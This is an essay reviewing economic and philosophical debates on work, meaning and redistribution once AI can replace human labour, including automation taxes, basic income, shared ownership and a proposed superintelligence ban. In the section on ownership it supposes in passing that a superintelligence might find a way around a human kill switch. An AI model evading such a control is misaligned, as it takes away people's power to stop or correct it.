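Every group in the review lived in an economy that needed workers, which affects what we can learn from each. The unemployed probably make life without work look worse than it would have to be, because they are poorer than their neighbours, didn't choose their situation and feel judged for it. A rich society without work could avoid all three problems.

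Evidence from retired people probably makes life without needed work look better than it would be. Most retirees spent decades doing work that others depended on, and the German result suggests that feeling they have earned their rest matters. Someone born after human work was no longer needed would have no such work to look back on. Volunteers have a similar advantage because people need their help, and they benefit more when they feel appreciated. If a child already had a perfect tutor, a retired teacher who spent an hour a week helping that child to read might benefit much less. The evidence on hobbies should carry over better, because people don't take up hobbies to meet someone else's need.

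People seem to value a job for more than its pay. In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working, although many cut their hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave. The average prize in one American study was $7.2 million. But the winners went back to employers who needed them and to colleagues who also had jobs. We can't infer from their choice whether people would go to a job that a machine could do better and almost for nothing.

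American housewives are a closer precedent. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and tinned food made much of their labour unnecessary in the twentieth century. At first they worked as hard as before, because everyone now expected whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many housewives felt that the constant activity no longer had much point, a feeling the writer Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963.

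These women did recover a sense of purpose, but many did so by taking up paid work. The share of women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century. Paid work would no longer be an option if machines did everything better, and Stevenson thinks society would have to give more recognition to roles such as carer, neighbour, mentor and artist. Money alone wouldn't give people a sense of purpose. She shows that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, but that in a survey of 132 countries, people in poorer ones were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The difference disappears once researchers account for religion, so poverty probably doesn't make life meaningful, but wealth doesn't seem to either.

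Marinescu answers that meaning depends more on a person's attitude than on what they do. Her first example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care, photographs trees and is kind to strangers. Hirayama better supports the other side, though, because other people need the work he does. Her second example, Sisyphus, fits a world without work better. Albert Camus asked his readers to imagine Sisyphus happy, though he pushes the same boulder up a hill forever and achieves nothing. Perhaps some people could live like that, but it seems a lot to ask of everyone. Marinescu herself warns that people may need encouragement to pursue what matters to them, as wages now encourage them to work.

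### Who should stop working first?

If people can live well without jobs, at least under good conditions, society might help them stop working. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) ask how a planner who wanted to maximize total wellbeing would allocate work as machines improved. They conclude that the planner would phase out work, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. These people have a comparative advantage in leisure because society loses the least when they stop working.

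A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose an hour of free time is worth 1 to everybody, and an extra unit of income is worth 1/c, where c is income per person, so money matters less as people get richer. Someone who produces w units an hour, and who gets enjoyment worth a from an hour on the job, should keep working as long as

w/c + a > 1.

Suppose an hour of free time is worth 1, and an hour of work is worth its output divided by income per person, plus any enjoyment the worker gets from it. Two people get no enjoyment from their jobs, and one produces 10 units an hour while the other produces 2. When income per person is 1, both should work. At 5, an hour of the second person's work is worth only 0.4, so that person should stop. At 20, an hour of the first person's work is worth 0.5, so the first should stop too. A third person, who also produces 10 but whose enjoyment of the job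 is worth 0.7 an hour, should keep working until income passes about 33. Someone whose enjoyment is worth more than 1 an hour should never stop, even if machines make their output worthless.

The calculation assumes that people who stop working still get a share of the income, which depends on policy. If they do, Korinek and Juelfs would let the least productive people stop first. Welfare systems commonly push these people into jobs instead, by making benefits depend on work.

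The evidence on retirement partly supports them. People from poorer backgrounds, or from physically hard jobs with little independence, often gain a sense of purpose when they retire, although the average retiree loses a little. Choice matters here too, and Korinek and Juelfs would offer people an unconditional income and let them decide whether to work. But the British and German findings suggest that the first to leave work would also be the most exposed to their neighbours' disapproval. Even a policy that looked generous could make them feel judged as less worthy, particularly if well-paid professionals kept their jobs for another ten years.

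Ober and Tasioulas disagree more deeply. They think work supports democracy, because people who contribute to the common good can see one another as equals. They doubt that a basic income would last in a country where many citizens had lost their skills and standing. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, governments have a reason to encourage work if it benefits others, for example by keeping politics stable, or if people underestimate how much a job does for them. But Korinek and Juelfs suspect that society could eventually provide these benefits in better ways.

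The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has yet measured well. A surgeon and a parking attendant may disagree about whether they would miss their jobs, and people change their minds as they age. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) concludes that the link between work and meaning is far less clear than people suppose and varies greatly between workers. That favours letting individuals choose whether to work over preserving jobs for everyone or abolishing them, but it doesn't help people who want a useful job if there are none.

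### Too much meaning?

Tyler Cowen (2026) expects the opposite problem for a long time to come. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk to Google DeepMind in July, he predicted that people would be "drenched in meaning" and exhausted by it, because they would have to rebuild nearly every institution around AI, including companies, charities, universities and political parties. He calls this the most ambitious task humanity has ever taken on, and thinks it will take much longer than the year or two that some people at Anthropic expect, but less than the forty years America took to make good use of electricity.

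Cowen first cites his own experience. He works harder because of AI, since the reward for learning to use it is high and the penalty for falling behind is growing. Each new model used to excite him, but now he looks at his calendar and wishes the developers would wait a week. Similarly, Stevenson says labour-saving machines left housewives busier, and she expects AI to do the same to office workers at first.

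However, people can be busy without having a purpose, and the housewives were both busy and unhappy. Some of what Cowen describes sounds more like anxiety than purpose. An 18-year-old who works frantically to avoid falling behind may lose sleep and still find life meaningful, but the pressure isn't obviously good for them. Cowen also predicts that about two-thirds of the well-educated professionals who now prosper by following the rules will lose that position within 20 to 25 years. They may find the rebuilding dramatic but not fulfilling.

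His forecast also assumes that people will do much of the rebuilding. He thinks many jobs will still require humans, and he puts a life of flute-playing and petting sheep in "some very distant future". Even if a superintelligence could redesign a university or a political party better than its members could, the members might still insist on doing it themselves, with good reason, since they have to live with the result. But they could do so only if they kept control over the decision.

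Cowen and Restrepo are mostly describing different periods. Cowen expects decades of intense work followed by a long stretch of leisure. He is 64 and doubts he will see that leisure unless AI lets him live to about 112.

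## Can the choice between augmentation and replacement be steered?

People who would rather stay useful than live on payments could try to change which machines companies build, as well as how the income from them is shared. Economists who favour this think AI development tends towards replacing people partly because of habits and incentives that a society could change. Their opponents think the tendency comes from the technology itself, or from competition that no single firm or country can escape.

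### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, named this problem the Turing Trap in a 2022 essay. Turing's test measures how well a machine imitates a person, and engineers who aim at imitation tend to build substitutes for people. It is a trap because workers then lose bargaining power, including the political power they would need to change course.

Brynjolfsson also thinks that automating what people already do is a poor way to get rich. Suppose an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. Nobody would have had to work, but people would still have had clay pots and tunics, and no vaccines. Most later gains came from doing things no Greek could do. This is a good argument against building machines that only copy people, but it doesn't show that people would stay necessary, because a superintelligence could also invent vaccines.

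Two economic incentives favor replacement. Mark Esposito and Aurélie Jean, writing in El Financiero, argue that replacing a worker is easy to price, finance and explain to investors. A tool that lets people do something new takes longer to pay off, and its benefits spread to more people, so the firm that built it captures less. The second incentive is tax, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than most income from capital. Suppose a job requires either $100 in take-home pay or $110 of machinery. If taxes add $30 to the pay and $5 to the machinery, the firm saves $15 by automating, even though the machine uses more resources.

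In July 2026 Brynjolfsson and three colleagues made this argument in a public statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Within days it had nearly 2,000, among them Paul Krugman from the left, Niall Ferguson from the right and former Google chief Eric Schmidt, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make AI complement humans, as quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

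The list of signatories is so broad partly because that demand leaves the method open. Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu both signed, though Brynjolfsson was puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections about AI and productivity (Fortune, 2026). Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson have had a working definition of the goal since February. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable (Conversable Economist, 2026). By that definition, satellite navigation was not pro-worker for taxi drivers, even though more people now drive taxis.

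### What would a laboratory build instead?

In an October 2026 essay, Unger and Narayanan give the most concrete answer. They want "white-box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can intervene partway through. Building these agents requires process traces, or records of how people do a job. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings can produce another, but it can't explain the steps without training on sketches and revisions. Programming agents are ahead because public code repositories preserve the steps of the work, while law and medicine have nothing similar.

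Unger and Narayanan also want agents to respond quickly enough for people to work alongside them. Two people can't hold a conversation if one of them leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question. Many programmers say that supervising agents has made them lose "flow", the state of being absorbed in their work, and Unger and Narayanan hope that faster agents could restore it. People would steer the agents throughout a task, whereas today they mostly give an instruction and check the result. Unger and Narayanan would rely on markets for much of this change, and report that a small but growing number of businesses are interested in the approach after disappointing attempts at full automation.

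### Is full automation where the technology leads?

Mechanize, the company for which Barnett and colleagues wrote about life after wages, denies that anyone is steering. Its founders argued in 2025 that a technology appears once the knowledge and materials for it exist, and that people influence when it arrives much more than what it turns out to be. Many inventions have been made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and peoples in Mexico and Eurasia developed farming, cities and writing without any contact. On this view, full automation is so valuable that somebody will build it, and those who hold back will only get it later. Mechanize also thinks people should want full automation, because it would bring new medicines and enormous wealth sooner.

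A company whose goal is full automation has a stake in that conclusion, but the examples are real. They are better evidence that people tend to discover useful things than of how widely people use them. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Italy, which had access to the same physics, closed its last ones after a referendum in 1987. Italy could manage without them, but refusal would be much harder for a country if the machines it turned down made its neighbours ten times richer.

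Acemoglu and Johnson dispute firms' frequent claim that competition leaves them no choice about technology. They cite evidence that firms make different choices in countries where workers have more power, and that those countries still have globally competitive businesses. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Joshua Gans, an economist who often disagrees with Acemoglu about AI, calls this a compelling case against inevitability. But those firms were choosing among machines that still needed people, so the evidence doesn't establish that firms would have the same freedom if AI-only rivals could charge 90% less.

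Competition might lead firms to automate more than their owners would like. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each keep all the wages they save by dismissing workers but lose only part of the spending those workers cut back, because the rest of the loss falls on other firms.

Suppose ten firms share a market. Each can save 30 by replacing its staff, but those workers would then spend less, which would cut the ten firms' combined profits by 50. A firm that automates bears a tenth of that loss, or 5, so it gains 25. If all ten automate, each saves 30 but loses 5 for each of the ten, or 50, and ends up 20 worse off.

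In the model, only a tax on automation fully corrects this. A tax of 45 in the example would make each firm bear the whole loss of 50, so none would automate. A basic income wouldn't change the decision, because customers would receive it whatever the firm did, and the firm would still gain 25 by automating. A tax on profits would take the same fraction whether or not the firm automated, so automating would still be more profitable. Retraining workers and giving them shares would help in part, because both let dismissed workers keep spending. The result depends on these firms losing the dismissed workers' spending, though. If the machines' owners spent their gains at the same firms, the trap would be weaker.

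Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) similarly concludes that a firm that slows down alone loses its market, so any slowdown would have to be required of every firm. Governments face the same problem with one another. In 26 crisis games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, former officials, business leaders and researchers found no easy answer to the rivalry between the United States and China. Adopting AI fast enough to keep up could worsen unrest at home, and slowing down could mean losing economic and strategic ground. These two-hour games show what experienced people expect, but they don't establish that an agreement is impossible.

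### Can anyone tell automation from augmentation?

To tax automation, officials must be able to recognise it. In *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, Gans (2025) questions the task model that Acemoglu and Restrepo made standard, in which either a person or a machine does each task. He compares it with a more general model in which both contribute to the same task, in proportions that vary across tasks. He thinks the standard model commits a "Lump of AI" fallacy and ignores what AI systems can do.

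Licklider's plotting computer would have helped the scientist and put the assistant out of work, so a tax inspector would have to decide whether to penalise it. A government can avoid some of these judgements by taxing wages and machines at the same rate, which also removes the distortion in the earlier example. Equal rates would stop the state from favouring replacement, but they wouldn't prevent replacement that is cheaper before tax.

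*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason why markets might not get the balance between augmentation and replacement right. It models people who get less meaning from a job once they know a machine could do it. Their employers may have to pay them more to make up for this, which makes the machine cheaper by comparison. A developer can therefore profit from a public demonstration before licensing anything, because the demonstration itself lowers the value of human work. So a profitable machine can do more harm than good, and the harm can start while everyone still has a job.

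### Does a complement stay a complement?

Freestyle chess players already had most of what Unger and Narayanan want. Their programs displayed evaluations, answered at once and took direction on every move. The human-computer teams still lost their advantage over engines playing alone, although nobody had redesigned the engines to exclude people.

The data used to train white-box agents could also speed up replacement. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already racing to record how people work, and they accuse Meta of studying its own employees "the better to replace them". A laboratory could use a detailed record of how a good lawyer drafts a contract to train an agent that explains its drafting to lawyers, or one that replaces them. It could change its mind about which to sell long after the lawyers had handed over the record.

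Their best reply is that keeping people involved has benefits besides accuracy. Someone who has followed the work can notice when a system is pursuing the wrong aim and take over if it fails. This is a strong argument for white-box design even in a superintelligence, which could be built to explain itself and wait for approval. But a firm would pay for this oversight only if it were worth the cost or required by law. Once machines can do nearly everything better than people, white-box design can keep people informed but can't make their labour scarce.

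Steering could still be worthwhile before then. Slower replacement gives investment time to keep pace, which protects wages in Korinek and Suh's model. It also means workers keep the power to strike for longer, and they could use it to bargain for a share of the machines.

### What would it cost to share the gains?

A government that accepted replacement might not need to transfer much at first. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses scenarios from Anthropic's economists. In the most extreme, AI makes American GDP in 2030 32.4 per cent higher than it would otherwise be, while labour's share falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent. Workers' total income barely changes, because 45.2 per cent of the larger GDP is about 60 per cent of what GDP would otherwise be. When Tabarrok extended the scenarios to ten years, labour as a whole needed compensation only in the modest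 one, where the economy grew too little to make up for labour's smaller share.

The total doesn't show the large losses for people in office jobs. Restoring the pay of cognitive occupations in the extreme scenario would take about 9 per cent of GDP, which Anthropic's economists consider unprecedented as a response to new technology. Tabarrok thinks this is too gloomy. He argues that accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead, and that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, during a slump. He would also move taxes from wages to consumption. If workers receive 45 per cent of income and do about 45 per cent of the spending, then for each dollar moved they pay a dollar less in wage tax and 45 cents more in consumption tax, a gain of 55 cents. A shift worth 5 per cent of GDP would therefore be worth 2.75 per cent of GDP to them.

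Shifting tax from wages to consumption works for partial replacement. If labour's share of income fell to 1 per cent, as in the two-task economy with 396 units of compute, there would be almost no wage tax left to shift, and people without wages would pay more for what they bought. Players in RAND's games also worried that income tax would bring in less just as more people needed help.

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11 per cent of GDP, with no new taxes or jobs. In the United States today, that is roughly $10,000 a year per person, which is more a supplement than a living income. The public would also need a claim on those profits, and Nayebi treats the size of that claim as one of the main things policy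 can change.

In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on each use of an AI model at the point of sale. The country where people use the AI would collect the money, wherever the servers were, so poor countries without data centres would also get revenue. But the tax would charge a doctor who consults AI at the same rate as a hospital that replaces her with it.

### Which policies hold up if the forecasts are wrong?

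Legislators will have to act before they know how far replacement will go. With this in mind, Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, compare eleven policies by their effects on people's agency, democratic power and welfare, their durability across different futures, and their feasibility.

A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures in futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy without labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated multi-agent system evaluated the measures, so the ranking is closer to structured opinion than to trial results.

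The recommendation makes sense in that the scheme's cost would adjust to how many people AI displaces. Suppose a government guarantees everyone $20,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar they earn. Someone with no earnings gets $20,000, someone earning $20,000 gets $10,000 on top, and someone earning $40,000 gets nothing. If AI displaces few people, the scheme is fairly cheap. If nobody can earn anything, everyone receives the full guarantee and the scheme becomes a basic income without a new law. The drawback is that people keep only half of what they earn, so some will refuse low-paid work they might otherwise have taken.

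In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider combinations of faster growth, more inequality, lost jobs and a rising share of income for capital. The possible responses they list include income support and both taxing and owning capital.

### Income, and the power to keep it

Ownership matters because a payment lasts only as long as somebody chooses to make it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income.

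| Arrangement | What people receive | Their power over the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | They vote for governments that tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares the state owns | Their government also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote the shares themselves, and dividends follow the firm abroad |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares and a device that controls real equipment | They can switch some of it off |

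A negative income tax belongs with basic income in the first row. Taxes on capital or tokens belong there too if the government simply pays out the proceeds. All of these protect income without changing who holds power. A tax on automation instead keeps people in jobs they could stop doing, but gives up some of the wealth the machines would have created.

A state fund gives people more power only if they control the state. In a country like Qatar it would mostly strengthen the rulers. Personal shares avoid that danger, but someone short of money might sell them, so Trammell and Ho consider limits on selling. One shareholder among a hundred million also has little influence unless they organise with others. Trammell and Ho also explain why a state might hand out shares instead of cash that people could use to buy their own. People may save too little, and concentrated ownership can harm everyone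 else, especially if the richest owners could use armies of autonomous drones to get their way.

Trammell and Ho offer their kill switch as an extreme illustration of the idea. People could use it to stop the machines, much as workers once stopped work by striking, though Trammell and Ho admit the risks of letting people destroy important equipment. A superintelligence might also find a way around the switch, so it would depend on solving the problem of control first.

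AI companies have started to offer shares voluntarily. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Anthropic has committed 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and that Elon Musk said he would give every American child one share in SpaceX. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution offered from above can't work, because the people a change affects usually have to force a new social contract on the powerful, and that the public hasn't yet decided what it wants. "Can't" is too strong, since shares are worth having whoever offers them. But the giver sets the terms, and 5 per cent of one company leaves the other 95 per cent with its existing owners. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), a British MP, wants the state to act instead, through a National AI Dividend Fund that would help to pay for the machines and share the returns.

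### Leaving superintelligence unbuilt

Some people would rather stop development. The Statement on Superintelligence, released by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden.

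Critics answered that the statement was too vague to turn into law. They also asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone had built something close to it, and who would enforce the ban. An authority able to inspect every large data centre in the world would itself hold alarming power. The three-line statement is vague, but a law could limit computing or dangerous abilities instead of defining intelligence. Researchers could also test methods of control on weaker systems. Enforcement is the harder problem, but very few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors would have an easier starting point than they do with most technologies.

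A ban would also delay the medicines and wealth that Mechanize wants to bring forward, and some people would die waiting for a cure. Supporters have to argue that reducing the risk of losing control justifies this harm. That argument is easier to make for a pause with conditions than for a permanent ban.

Local halts to data centre construction are already popular. Byrne notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, both called for a stop to new data centres in 2026. A pause in one state gives residents some control over their land and power supply, but it does little to slow AI because construction can move to another state.

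Even a worldwide ban on superintelligence would do less to protect jobs than to keep AI under human control, because in Restrepo's model AGI is enough to hold wages down. For someone worried about work, the ban's value would lie in requiring public support before superintelligence could be built. The public could ask for shares, votes and laws in return for its consent, while companies and governments still needed it.
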